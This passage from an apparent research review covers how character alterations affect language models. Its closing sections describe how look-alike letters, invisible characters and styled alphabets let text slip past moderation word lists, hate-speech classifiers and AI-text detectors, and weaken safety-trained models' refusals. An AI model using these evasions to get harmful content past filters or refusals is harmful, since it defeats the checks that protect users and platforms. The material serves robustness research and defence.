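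Adding accents reduced accuracy more than five times as much as substituting homoglyphs, although both break up familiar tokens. This is probably partly because accents affected more letters, since almost any letter can take an accent but only some Latin letters have a convincing double in Cyrillic or Greek. The test does not hold the number of altered letters constant, so it does not show that a single accent does more harm than a single homoglyph.

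Changes that use only ordinary keyboard characters can also cause losses of this size. On average, spacing out the letters of English text lowered accuracy by 0.64, and putting hyphens between them lowered it by 0.67. Models this small evidently have trouble whenever most of the words in a question lose their usual form.

A splitting pattern that keeps marks with their letters gave no clear advantage either. The accuracy drop on Persian vowel marks was 0.47 with both tokenizers that use GPT-4o's pattern (GPT-4o's own and Tekken), and 0.42 with GPT-2's, which cuts at every mark. The pattern saves tokens, but a marked word is still unfamiliar to a model that has rarely seen it with its marks.

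### Why XGLM reads styled letters but not added accents

NFKC converts styled letters to plain ones before they reach XGLM, whose accuracy on such text fell by an average of only 0.09, compared with 0.63 for the other thirteen models. XGLM's drop was smallest for script letters (0.02) and largest for enclosed ones (0.19). Some enclosed letters are parenthesized, and NFKC turns each of these into an opening bracket, the letter and a closing bracket. "Python" then becomes "(P)(y)(t)(h)(o)(n)", which may explain some of the remaining errors.

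XGLM's drop was 0.63 on text with added accents, slightly worse than average. NFKC keeps these accents because Unicode doesn't record ñ as a variant of n, the way it records a double-struck p as a variant of p. In Spanish, for example, n and ñ are different letters. NFKC also cannot undo strikethrough, which people imitate with combining marks, or upside-down text, which they imitate with unrelated letters of the right shape. XGLM's drop on upside-down text was 0.87, which put its accuracy below chance.

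The Unicode formatting column in the paper's summary table shows a drop of 0.11 for XGLM and 0.53 for the average model. These figures match the combined results for styled letters and a smaller test of formatted science text, so the column evidently leaves out added accents. XGLM's good score there does not extend to stray marks.

### Marks and invisible characters in Persian, Chinese and Italian

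Persian, like Arabic, normally leaves short vowels unwritten, so a question with all its vowel marks is correct but unusual. The average drop of 0.41 therefore occurs on valid text. This result fits the earlier finding that much larger models also score lower on fully marked Arabic.

Altıntaş and colleagues report a similar drop, 0.49, for Chinese with diacritics, and conclude that models trained on unmarked text struggle when marks appear. But this test also replaced the Chinese characters with pinyin, the standard Latin spelling of Mandarin, using accents for the tones. Pinyin without tone marks caused a larger drop, 0.60, so most of the loss seems to come from the change of script, and the tone marks may even have helped.

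The Italian test replaced accents with wrong ones, such as é for è. This left most of the text intact, and the average drop was only 0.10.

Extra invisible characters made almost no difference in Chinese but caused an average drop of 0.24 in Persian. Altıntaş and colleagues suggest that Persian is more sensitive because its spelling relies on both spaces and the zero-width non-joiner, and a misplaced invisible character can interfere with either. mBERT's tokenizer, which removes or replaces such characters, had the smallest drop in Persian (0.09) and none in Chinese.

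ByT5 uses single bytes as tokens, so it has no word tokens for an unusual character to break. This seems to help with light changes. Its accuracy drop was 0.06 for both homoglyphs and English spelling mistakes, and its accuracy rose with invisible characters in Chinese (a drop of −0.11). It did no better than the other models on heavier changes, with drops of 0.61 for added accents, 0.58 for styled letters and 0.42 for Persian vowel marks.

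Broken tokens therefore can't fully explain why accents reduce accuracy. A model that reads bytes still has to learn that é resembles e. As a single code point, é is the bytes C3 A9, neither of which matches 65, the byte for e. ByT5's model also had less training text, because 100 billion tokens amount to only 100 gigabytes when each token is a byte, while 100 billion XGLM tokens cover 477 gigabytes.

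### Model size and the limits of the test

To measure the effect of size, Altıntaş and colleagues trained models with Llama 3.2's tokenizer at three sizes:

| | 300 million parameters | 1 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on normal questions | 78% | 87% | 93% |
| Average drop, all changes | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Drop on Unicode formatting | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Drop on Persian and Chinese diacritics | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
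| Drop on typos and similar noise in English | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.09 |

The largest of the three models answered more questions correctly and handled typos better, but it lost just as large a share of its accuracy on styled letters. All three were trained on the same kind and amount of data, so the experiment shows that extra parameters alone do little to help with styled letters. It didn't test the effect of training on far more text, which developers usually also do with large models.

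The ranking of the tokenizers is less certain than the overall pattern. Llama 3.2's tokenizer had the worst result of the fourteen on Persian and Chinese diacritics, with a drop of 0.55. But when Altıntaş and colleagues retrained the same model from two other sets of random starting values, one version had a drop of 0.44, the average for all fourteen tokenizers. A difference of a few hundredths between two tokenizers is therefore little evidence that one is better than the other.

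The number of questions is also small. The 1,180 English items cover 42 kinds of change, or about 28 items for each kind, so one extra mistake lowers accuracy on that kind by almost four percentage points. The amount of training text does not seem to matter much. Four of the models had almost the same average drop in accuracy after they were retrained on identical text instead of equal numbers of tokens.

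More important for chatbot users, these are small base models, trained only to continue text and not to follow instructions. They cannot reason step by step before answering or flag a garbled question. A model with those abilities might decode a strange sentence before answering it.

### Released models with the same tokenizers

Altıntaş and colleagues gave their questions to 25 released models as well. The average drop for the 20 multilingual ones was 0.16, compared with 0.24 for the fourteen models they had trained themselves. The paper concludes that these improvements are modest and that the tokenizer matters more than size or training. The results for Unicode formatting suggest otherwise, because the drop varies widely between models that share a tokenizer:

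| Tokenizer | Model trained for the study | Small released model | Larger released model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 0.57 | 0.37 (2B) | 0.34 (9B) |
| Qwen 3 | 0.57 | 0.52 (1.7B) | 0.30 (8B) |
| Llama 3 | 0.59 | 0.59 (1B) | 0.47 (8B) |

Gemma 2 2B uses the same tokenizer as the study's models but was trained on two trillion tokens, about twenty times as many, and its drop is about a third smaller. The drop doesn't shrink steadily with model size, since Qwen's 14B and 30B models had drops of 0.37 and 0.36, both larger than the 8B model's. These models also differ in their data and training methods, so the table cannot show which difference helped. But it does show that a model can avoid a loss of nearly 60% even if its tokenizer doesn't use NFKC.

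The relative drop can also make a weak model look robust. XGLM 564M has the lowest average drop among the released models, 0.09, but it answered only 25% of the normal Persian questions correctly, the same as guessing, so altered text could hardly make it worse.

The results for released models do not list homoglyphs or added accents in English separately, so evidence on how larger models handle them has to come from other tests. Most of those tests use styled letters or look-alikes.

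### Styled letters in commercial models

In *TinyAttack*, Mamta, Grecu and Cocarascu (2026) rewrote text in five styles of Unicode letters and tested language models on it. Performance fell by 29–92% for open models from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen families, and by 6–88.5% for commercial Gemini and GPT models. *Style Attack Disguise* (2025) found that styled letters and letter-like emoji disrupt sentiment classification and translation in both language models and commercial services.

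The effect of styling on commercial models ranged from almost no loss of performance to almost total loss, so there is no typical figure. Both papers describe deliberate attempts to make models fail, so their results better indicate what a determined person could achieve than what happens when someone pastes a decorative heading.

In an older study, *Impact of Non-Standard Unicode Characters on Security and Comprehension*, Daniel and Pal (2024) sent fifteen models the question "Can you understand me?" in more than twenty character sets. Llama 2 70B misread the double-struck version as a question about linear algebra, and Phi-3 Mini misread it as one about complex numbers. Gemma 7B answered the version in fullwidth letters, which normally occur in East Asian text, in a mixture of English and Japanese. GPT-3.5 answered most versions with a Python program.

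Several of these mistakes reflect how the characters are usually used. Mathematicians write ℂ for the complex numbers, so it is reasonable for a model that has seen double-struck letters mainly in mathematics to predict more mathematics after one. The model has learned this use of the character, but not that it can also stand for an ordinary letter in a sentence.

Stronger models already did much better in 2024. Claude 3 Haiku understood many of the styles, and GPT-4 could both read and write styled Latin letters. But GPT-4 failed to understand a Greek greeting in bold mathematical letters even though it recognized a single letter in that style, so knowing what each character stands for was evidently not enough to read the words.

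### Sinhala in two scripts

In everyday writing, mixed-script text more often combines words in different scripts than letters from different scripts within one word. Sinhala, a language of Sri Lanka, has its own script, but many people type it in Latin letters online or switch between the two. In *Script Sensitivity*, Rajapakse and Weerasinghe (2026) tested 24 open models, with 350 million to 14 billion parameters, on such text. They used 500 sentences, each written in both Sinhala script and Latin letters, and another 500 in which people had mixed the two.

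They measured perplexity, which for a text of *N* tokens is:

perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) Σ log *P*(*w*ᵢ | *w*₁, …, *w*ᵢ₋₁) )

Here *P* is the probability the model assigned to each token *w*ᵢ given the tokens before it. A perplexity of 4 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

For the median model, perplexity was 2.0 times as high on mixed text as on Sinhala script, and 312 times as high on romanized Sinhala, which is written in Latin letters. Rajapakse and Weerasinghe conclude that models handle mixed text fairly well but romanized Sinhala very badly. They also found almost no correlation between a model's size and its perplexity on any of the three kinds of text.

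Perplexity per token is a poor basis for these comparisons because the tokens differ. Every Sinhala letter takes three bytes in UTF-8. The first is always E0 and the second is B6 or B7, so a tokenizer that splits Sinhala into bytes produces many tokens that are very easy to predict, which lowers the average perplexity. This is probably why Pythia-410M, a small model trained mostly on English, had the best score on Sinhala script, 2.58.

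Pythia's perplexity was 1,245 on Latin letters and about 2.58 on Sinhala script, a 483-fold difference. Perplexity is measured per token, so the difficulty of predicting a whole sentence also depends on how many tokens it takes in each script. Suppose a sentence takes 72 tokens in Sinhala script and 18 in Latin letters. The model's total uncertainty about the sentence is the number of tokens times the logarithm of the perplexity, or 72 × ln 2.58 ≈ 68 for Sinhala script and 18 × ln 1,245 ≈ 128 for Latin letters. With these assumed token counts, the romanized sentence is about twice as hard to predict as the original.

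The same problem affects comparisons of model sizes across families, because their tokenizers differ. Within a family that shares a tokenizer, larger models did better. Perplexity on mixed text fell from 8.57 for Llama 3.2 1B to 7.42 for the 3B model and 6.38 for Llama 3.1 8B, and the OPT and BLOOM families show the same trend. A model that predicts a sentence poorly may still answer questions about it correctly, so the study does not establish how many questions in mixed Sinhala a model would get wrong.

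### Look-alike letters in whole documents

The clearest evidence that recent models can understand altered text comes from a small set of tests in February 2026. For *Your LLM reads Unicode codepoints, not glyphs. That's an attack surface*, paultendo replaced letters in documents such as contracts with look-alikes from other scripts and checked whether models still understood them. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 interpreted every altered passage correctly, even when 57% of the characters were look-alikes. They never reversed the meaning of a clause or left one out. A companion post, *The new DDoS*, reports this result for characters that look exactly like the letters they replace.

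The tests covered four models, eight kinds of alteration and three types of document in just over 130 calls, so most combinations can have had only one or two attempts. Even if all 130 calls had gone to the two models named above and none had failed, the true failure rate could still be about 2%. paultendo also develops a program that removes look-alike characters from text, which is a reason to treat the post's warnings about other software with caution. It gives less reason to doubt the finding that the models can understand a document without the program.

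These models coped with a large share of altered letters, whereas the billion-parameter models lost about a tenth of their accuracy on homoglyphs. The amount of alteration therefore doesn't explain the difference. The newer models are far more capable, and a contract provides much more context than a six-word question. If one word in a clause is unclear, the rest of the clause and the usual phrasing of contracts narrow down what it can be.

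How much accuracy falls also depends on the task. paultendo contrasts the results with a study by Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov, who put Cyrillic letters into financial headlines. FinBERT, a model for financial text, failed to match 99.1% of the altered headlines to the right company's shares. paultendo attributes this to the task, since matching a name to a stock symbol depends on the exact name, while the meaning of a contract clause does not. But FinBERT is also a much older and smaller model, and nobody tested the same model on both tasks, so the model may account for some of the difference.

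The type of character may explain why some commercial models still did so badly in *TinyAttack*. A document with 57% look-alikes keeps 43% of its original characters, which can help a model recognize the words, whereas text written entirely in a styled alphabet keeps none of its original letters. The tasks and the way the attackers chose their changes may also have contributed, but the two sets of results differ too much in design to separate these causes.

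### Heavily stacked marks and marks from other scripts

None of these 2026 studies measured how well leading models read letters with large stacks of combining marks, or letters with marks from another script, such as a Hebrew vowel point on a Latin consonant. Daniel and Pal included one character set with many marks above and below the letters, but they scored each model on its total errors over 38 queries, so there is no separate accuracy figure for that set. The models they tested date from 2024 or earlier.

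For stacks of combining marks, the nearest measurement is the drop of 0.60 for added accents in English, which comes from models with a billion parameters. The good results with look-alikes may not carry over, because a homoglyph replaces a letter with one other character, while a stack of marks leaves every letter in place and in order but may put dozens of other code points between one letter and the next.

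## How a model recovers a word from broken pieces

In a 2024 test by Creo and Pudasaini, which paultendo cites, swapping 10% of a text's characters for look-alikes changed 70% of its tokens. Yet recent models can understand contracts with far more replacements, so they must be able to combine tokens they have rarely or never seen next to each other.

A familiar word can reach a model as an unfamiliar sequence of tokens in two ways. Suppose the vocabulary has a token for "naive". A program can bypass the tokenizer and give the model the tokens "n", "a" and "ive" instead. This retokenized text has the same bytes as the original, divided differently. If someone types the word with a Cyrillic а, the tokenizer itself may produce "n", "а" and "ive". This re-encoded text looks the same as the original, but one letter has different bytes. To recover the word from retokenized text, a model must have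 learned how the tokens are spelled. Re-encoded text also requires it to have learned that a Cyrillic а can stand for a Latin a.

### The same text in smaller pieces

A text's canonical tokenization is the token sequence its tokenizer produces, and most models see no other kind in training. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested three models, without any extra training, on questions tokenized in other ways. They made some tokenizations at random by repeatedly splitting tokens into two smaller tokens from the vocabulary, so that every finer division of the text was equally likely. They also split the text into single characters. The table shows the average share of their normal performance that the models kept across 20 tests of knowledge, reasoning, reading and mathematics.

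| Model | Random tokenization | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The 93.4% that others often quote is therefore the result for the best of the three models. paultendo also applies this figure to look-alike letters, although Zheng and colleagues did not change any characters.

The averages combine very different results on individual tests. With random tokenization, Qwen lost only 1.8 percentage points on difficult science questions but 16.8 on the Winograd test, in which a model must decide which of two nouns a pronoun refers to. When words were split into single characters, Qwen's Winograd score fell from 72.4% to 45.8%, no better than guessing. OLMo's science score fell from 77.0% to 39.6%, still above the 25% expected from guessing.

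Smaller pieces can help when a task depends on individual characters. When text was split into single characters, Llama's accuracy rose from 66.5% to 73.5% at counting letters and from 68.6% to 82.9% at choosing the right description of a piece of code. Its accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2% when Zheng and colleagues grouped the digits from the right. Llama's tokenizer groups them from the left, so 1000000 becomes 100, 000 and 0 instead of 1, 000 and 000.

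Most of these tests were in English. In *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) repeated the experiment in 27 languages. On average, random tokenization reduced performance by 9.9% for Gemma 3 12B, 11.4% for Qwen3 8B and 23.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The losses were larger in languages whose words the tokenizer already splits into many pieces. Longer token sequences can't explain the whole loss, because most of it remained when Ghosh and Jyothi used only tokenizations within 5% of the normal length.

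The main comparison excludes nine languages, including Nepali, Bengali and Tamil, because Qwen's tokenizer already splits their words almost into single characters. The averages therefore leave out some of the languages whose words are split most finely.

### Why chat models cope and base models do not

Base models, which have learned only to continue text, do badly with retokenized questions. When Zheng and colleagues gave them questions split into single-character tokens, the models answered with words like "Yoou" and "haviin", although the answers sometimes fitted the question. Most of the improvement came with instruction tuning, in which developers train a model on pairs of instructions and answers.

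Zheng and colleagues tuned a small Llama model in several ways to find out which part of this training mattered. They measured the share of words in its answers that were among the 10,000 most common English words. The share was 79% after normal tuning and 7% when they removed the markers that separate the instruction from the answer. It was 18% when they kept the markers but replaced the instructions and answers with passages cut in two, so that the model only learned to continue a text.

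Zheng and colleagues suggest that both kinds of model recognize the words but treat them as misspelled. They think a base model imitates the apparent mistakes as it continues the text, while a tuned model has learned to answer in good English however the question is written. Two further tests fit this explanation. The base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B repeated retokenized words correctly about equally often (90.8% and 92.0%). When the models had to pick the misspelled word from a pair containing a real misspelling and a correct word in unusual tokens, they scored 48.2% and 55.8%, close to chance. This shows that the models could not tell the two apart, but it does not quite show that they treated the correct word as misspelled.

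### How the pieces become a word

Each token starts with its own embedding, and the embedding of "ive" doesn't show that "n" and "a" came before it. The model then updates each token's values in a series of layers (32 in Llama 2 7B). In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token's values separately. Information moves only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the model can first combine all the pieces of a word at the last piece.

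In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) showed that a representation of the whole word forms at its last piece. They split words that normally have their own token (for example, "cats" into "ca" and "ts") and compared the model's hidden state at the last piece with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. In the middle layers of Llama 2 7B, the closest match was the whole word in more than 80% of cases.

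The next experiment tested whether the model uses this representation. Given a country name split into two pieces, the model named the right capital 88% of the time. Removing the feed-forward outputs that matched the country's name, in about 5% of layers, lowered accuracy to 41%. Removing the same number of outputs at random lowered it only to 74%.

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, located the start of the process more exactly. They measured how well a model rebuilt a split word by comparing the values at its last piece, near the end of the model, with those for the same word as a single token. In Llama 2 7B, the similarity was 0.91 for "poor" split into "po" and "or", but 0.48 for "error" split into "err" and "or". The last piece is the same in both words, so the difference must come from what attention brings in from the first piece.

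To test this, Busigin and Pinter took pairs of split words, ran the model on one word, and replaced the output of a single part of the model with that part's output for the other word. Copying the attention output at the last piece from "po or" into "err or" moved the result towards "poor". Over 6,409 pairs, copying it in the second layer closed 53% of the gap, more than in any other layer.

Another test used pairs of words that share their first piece, such as "folder" and "food", which both begin with "fo". For these pairs, copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the feed-forward output of the same layer closed 53%. Attention therefore brings in information about the earlier piece, and the feed-forward network combines it with the last piece.

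Longer words take more layers to recover because the middle pieces pass information along. Most of the recovery was complete by the third layer for two-piece words and by the seventh for six-piece words. Busigin and Pinter found the same division of labor in all twelve models they tested, though older designs spread it over more layers.

When the process fails, the model may treat pieces of one word as separate words. Llama handled "ad" plus "vanced" almost like the normal word "advanced". But after "advance" plus "d", it predicted continuations such as "raft" and "iet", apparently because it treated the "d" as the start of a new word, such as "draft" or "diet".

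The same process works on single characters. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) blocked attention between the letters of each word in the first five layers, and the model recovered fewer words. Blocking this attention from an early layer onwards also lowered accuracy on questions, while blocking it only in later layers had much less effect.

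The share of words a model recovers does not by itself predict how well it handles broken words. Gemma 2 9B recovered about 96% of the words and Qwen2.5 7B about half, yet both lost only a few points on easy science questions. Llama 3.2 3B recovered 70% and lost 36 points. Yang and colleagues found that early recovery matters more, at least within a model family. Their measure may also miss words that a model represents differently.

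All these results have exceptions. Models often fail on unfamiliar pairs of incomplete tokens. For 22.6% of the words that normally take several tokens, Kaplan and colleagues could not recover the word from any layer.

### Misspelled and scrambled words

A misspelling changes a word's letters as well as how it is split into tokens, which makes it more like re-encoded text. Even a small change to the spelling makes a word much harder to recover than splitting alone does. Kaplan and colleagues took words that normally have their own token and either split them or swapped, deleted or added a letter. In its best layer, Llama 2 7B matched about 40% of the misspelled words to the correct word, half the share for words that were only split. Counting a match in any layer, it recovered 66% of the misspelled words and 93% of the split ones.

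In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of a model that respond specifically to wrong letters by comparing misspelled words, such as "youneg" for "young", with correct words split into the same number of tokens. The neurons that reacted most strongly to misspellings were in the early layers of Gemma 2 and in the late layers of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. All three families also had many such neurons in the middle layers, where models draw on a wider context.

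Tsuji and colleagues concluded that these neurons help with general language processing as well as with misspellings. When they switched the neurons off in Gemma 2 2B, accuracy fell from 86% to 73% on misspelled text and from 100% to 84% on correct text.

### Characters that only look alike

None of the experiments that examined models' internals used look-alike letters. A model probably processes a Latin-script word containing one Cyrillic letter much as it does a misspelled word, since most of the word's pieces are intact, but this is an extrapolation. How well the model recovers the word should depend on whether it has learned that the Cyrillic letter resembles the Latin one.

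A model receives only token numbers, so its embeddings of look-alike characters may have little in common. *Hot-Start Chinese Language Modeling* (2026) compares pairs of look-alike Chinese characters, such as 戊 and 戌, in two models. Their embeddings were practically unrelated in the model that received only character numbers, with a cosine similarity of about 0.01 or less. The similarity was about 0.26 in the model that received images of the characters.

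A model can still learn the connection from text in which people use two characters for the same purpose. Many people, for example, type Romanian without its marks. *Neurograf v1* (2026), a report on a family of Romanian models, explains that a model has to learn that replacing ă with a, or î with i, usually doesn't change the meaning. It must also learn when it does. For instance, fată means "a girl" and fata means "the girl", while în means "in" and in means "flax". Without the marks, only context distinguishes such words.

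Models have probably learned about Cyrillic and Greek look-alikes from similar evidence, such as typing mistakes, faulty scans and pages that list confusable characters. This evidence must be much more common for some characters than for others. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) reports that popular models recognize some look-alikes but not others. Gemini, for example, failed to recognize a variant of the digit 7 that people can easily read.

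### Marks on letters that never carry them

A stray mark leaves every letter of a word in place but adds a code point, and often makes the tokenizer split the word in new places. If the mark appeared on other letters in training, as an acute accent would, the model may have learned that spellings with and without accents often represent the same word. These studies, like those on accuracy, did not test marks from another script. Letters combined with such marks would appear very rarely, if at all, in a model's training data.

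In the closest experiment, Tsuji and colleagues inserted a random letter or digit into an important word of a definition and asked models for the word it defined. One insertion lowered accuracy from 100% to 86% in Gemma 2 2B and to 95% in the 27B model. An unfamiliar mark is also an insertion, so a large model may well cope with one or two. But a stray mark has different bytes from an extra letter, and the tokenizer splits the text around it differently. Small models also lost more than half of their correct answers when accents covered an English text. The result for one inserted letter is therefore weak evidence for how models handle text with marks on most of its letters.

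### How much context helps

Context helps because it makes some words more likely than others. In a simplified form, the probability of a word given its damaged pieces and the text around it is

*P*(word | pieces, context) ∝ *P*(pieces | word) × *P*(word | context)

The following examples describe the problem, not the model's actual calculation. Suppose one letter is unreadable in "The vet examined the c?t", and that "cat", "cot" and "cut" fit the remaining letters equally well. If the sentence makes "cat" 100 times as likely as each of the others, the probability of "cat" is 100/102, or 98%. In a random code of capital letters and digits, an unreadable character has 36 equally likely values, and the surrounding text can't narrow them down.

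Experiments have given conflicting results on how much models use context to rebuild a word. In *Word Form Matters*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025) scrambled the inner letters of long words, for example turning "relationship" into "relatinioshp", and compared the values the model computed for the scrambled and normal words. The more letters they scrambled, the less similar the values became, but removing all the surrounding words made hardly any difference.

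paultendo, on the other hand, credits context for the good results with contracts. Both may be right. Wang and colleagues used only words of at least ten letters, which are often recognizable by themselves, and they measured the representation of the word, not whether the model answered questions correctly. A model can understand a clause from its other words even if it never fully rebuilds the damaged one.

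Names are harder to predict from context than ordinary words but easier than random codes. A famous company's name is predictable in a sentence about its products, while a stranger's surname could be almost anything. Busigin and Pinter could not test most names, technical terms and rare words because these have no single-token version to compare with, so the best evidence about word assembly comes from common words.

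Codes and passwords also have to be correct to the exact character. A model can often copy an unfamiliar string token by token without recognizing it. But if it replaces a Cyrillic а with a Latin a, as it might reasonably do in a sentence, a password no longer works. The same replacement would be correct if someone had pasted the Cyrillic letter into a product code by mistake, and the string alone doesn't show which case applies.

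## When a person, a filter and a model read a string differently

Many services use a filter, either a word list or a classifier, to check the text going into or out of a language model. Filters fail on altered characters mainly because the person, the filter and the model each work from a different form of the text. A person goes by the shapes on the screen, and a word list compares code points. A classifier and a language model both use tokens, but they usually have different tokenizers and very different amounts of training.

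### One word and three results

Suppose a gardening forum hides every post that contains the word "orange", and someone types the word with a Cyrillic о. Readers see nothing unusual. The word in the forum's list begins with U+006F, but the word in the post begins with U+043E, so the two don't match and the post stays up. This can also happen by accident, for example when the list and the post encode the é in "café" differently.

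A classifier doesn't need an exact match, but its tokenizer may split the altered word into "о" and "range", a common word with another meaning. Whether the classifier still connects the post with fruit depends on whether its training examples included such spellings.

A large language model may receive similar pieces, but recent models understood whole contracts full of look-alike characters, so they should rarely misread a sentence about fruit with one altered letter. If someone sends the post to a chatbot whose input is filtered by the same word list, the post gets through and the chatbot answers as if it contained the ordinary word.

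This kind of failure happens only when the filter misses a word that the model can still read. Switching to a more capable model while keeping the old filter can therefore make the problem worse.

### Moderation of abusive language

In tests, filters performed worse on text that people had altered. *NoisyHate* (2023) reports this for the commercial Perspective API, and *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Cooper, Surdeanu and Blanco, 2023) reports it for open classifiers.

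Cooper and colleagues worked with real posts. In December 2022 they searched Twitter for offensive words containing Cyrillic look-alikes and collected 90,788 tweets from 31,878 accounts. Two annotators read a random sample of 700 and classed 40% as hate speech. The researchers then ran seven open hate-speech classifiers on the sample and calculated the F1 score of each:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

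Here *P* is the share of flagged tweets that are hate speech, and *R* is the share of hate speech that the classifier flags. The seven scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.52, and the weakest classifier flagged only 2% of the hate speech. After the researchers replaced every look-alike with the Latin letter it resembles, that classifier flagged 48%, and the seven scores rose to between 0.59 and 0.71.

The characters also caused Twitter to misidentify the language of posts. The annotators judged 92% of the sample to be in English, but Twitter had labelled only 21% as English and 61% as Czech, which doesn't use Cyrillic. A platform that chooses its filter by language could run the wrong one on such posts.

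A follow-up study provides the most direct evidence that a model can recover what a filter misses. Cooper, Blanco and Surdeanu (2025), in *The Lies Characters Tell*, gave the same 700 tweets to GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model, with instructions and a few examples of how to restore the letters. They then ran four of the classifiers on the result:

| Text given to the classifiers | F1 scores of the four classifiers |
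|---|---|
| Tweets as posted | 0.24–0.52 |
| Letters restored by GPT-4o-mini | 0.56–0.69 |
| Letters restored by people | 0.57–0.71 |

The classifiers did almost as well with GPT-4o-mini's version as with the human one, so the model had recovered nearly all the information needed for classification. However, it had been told to look for altered letters, which a chatbot normally isn't.

Models vary a lot in how well they recover disguised text. In *RiskChainBench*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) had ten models restore 3,600 synthetic Chinese messages that hid a web address behind emoji, similar-sounding words and look-alikes. The best model recovered the right address in 95.2% of cases and the worst in 35.2%. The study did not test whether a filter would have missed the hidden addresses.

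Language models can also moderate posts themselves. In *SinoGlyphBench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered some characters in Chinese posts and had twelve models from six families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, judge the posts before and after the change. The altered characters remained readable. Two annotators who saw them one at a time, without context, identified the original in 99.1% of cases.

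After the change, the share of harmful posts that the models missed rose by 6.1 percentage points, and the share of acceptable posts that they called harmful rose by 4.7 points. Altering only the words that made a post harmful hurt performance more than altering only the words around them. Warning the models about disguised characters improved performance by little more than one point.

Wang and colleagues also report that the models misjudged 24.3% of the posts they had originally judged correctly. Overall accuracy fell by only 5.0 points because the models also corrected some of their earlier mistakes. For example, a model that first judged 65 of 100 posts correctly would get about 16 of those wrong and about 11 others newly right, leaving 60 correct. Many of the changes therefore look like inconsistency on borderline posts. The human labels were uncertain too. Before the annotators settled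 their differences, their agreement was 0.33, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The models also had to write out the text they saw and the message they thought it carried. Depending on how strictly Wang and colleagues scored these answers, between 27% and 39% of responses got both right but still gave the wrong label, so reading the characters is not the only difficulty. But the models also mislabelled about a third of the unaltered posts in a smaller, balanced set, so the alterations can't account for all of these errors.

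### Detectors of machine-written text

Schools, publishers and platforms use detectors to judge whether a person or a language model wrote a text. Some detectors are classifiers trained on examples of human and machine writing. Others run the text through a language model and measure how predictable it is, since machine-written text tends to be more predictable. Both kinds depend on tokens, so changes to the text that no reader would notice can affect their results.

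Most studies alter only the machine-written text, to find out whether it escapes detection. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, altered the human text as well. They set nine detectors to flag 1% of normal human documents and then measured what the detectors flagged after each change. The table shows six of them:

| Detector | Normal machine text flagged | Invisible characters: machine / human text flagged | Look-alikes: machine / human text flagged |
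|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 21% | 95% / 98% | 11% / 0% |
| Binoculars | 74% | 80% / 62% | 16% / 0% |
| Lastde | 41% | 22% / 10% | 69% / 71% |
| Fast-DetectGPT with GPT-2 | 38% | 0% / 0% | 61% / 70% |
| RADAR (trained classifier) | 24% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| RoBERTa (trained classifier) | 23% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

The two trained classifiers missed all the altered machine text. Several other detectors flagged most of the human-written documents as machine-written. The log-likelihood detector, which measures only predictability, flagged 98% of the human documents that contained invisible characters. A likely reason is that a recurring invisible character is very easy to predict, which makes the whole text look predictable.

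A test that alters only the machine text would make this detector look excellent. Let *S* be the detector's score, *M*ₐ an altered machine text, *H* a normal human text and *H*ₐ an altered one. The usual test and the one by Shill and Nandi measure different probabilities:

usual test: *P*( *S*(*M*ₐ) > *S*(*H*) )

both texts altered: *P*( *S*(*M*ₐ) > *S*(*H*ₐ) )

A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. With invisible characters, the log-likelihood detector scored 0.996 on the usual test but only 0.576 when both texts contained the characters. It was evidently detecting the characters rather than who wrote the text.

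Fast-DetectGPT separated normal human and machine text better when Shill and Nandi ran it with a pair of larger models instead of GPT-Neo. But it also wrongly flagged 99.9% of the human documents with invisible characters as machine-written, compared with 2% with GPT-Neo.

These figures come from English documents with invisible characters throughout, so they don't apply to someone who pastes in one or two by accident. After Shill and Nandi cleaned the text, the log-likelihood detector's false positive rate fell back to 1%.

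Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, measured how the number of look-alike characters affects a RoBERTa classifier that detects machine-written text. With 5% of the characters replaced, about 15 per text, the classifier missed 13% of the machine-written texts. It missed 32% with 10% replaced and 41% with 20% replaced, and further replacements made no difference. NFKC normalization didn't help, as expected when the look-alikes come from another alphabet, but using a table of look-alikes reduced the misses from 41% to 2%. The classifier was unreliable even on normal text, labelling 76% of human-written scientific abstracts as machine-written.

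A third study, *DeBERTa-ConPara* (Mady, Li and colleagues, 2026), separates the effect of the training data from that of the detector's design by training the same classifier on two versions of a large collection. The original version included texts with look-alike and invisible characters. Cleaning made these texts identical to normal ones, and the researchers removed the duplicates.

| Training collection | Normal text detected | With look-alikes | With invisible characters |
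|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaned | 95% | 11% | 1% |
| Original, with altered texts | 97% | 86% | 74% |

All detection rates are for a setting that flags 1% of human texts. The version trained on cleaned text had fewer examples but did almost as well on normal text, so the smaller training set can't explain its failure on altered text. Each figure comes from a single training run. Repeated runs of one version differed by up to 11 points overall, which is far less than the gaps in the last two columns. Training on the original text and cleaning inputs before detection raised the rates in both columns to 97%.

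### Why models may refuse less reliably

*Special-Character Adversarial Attacks on Open-Source Language Models* (Sarabamoun, 2025) found that safety-trained open models also refuse harmful requests less reliably when the characters are altered.

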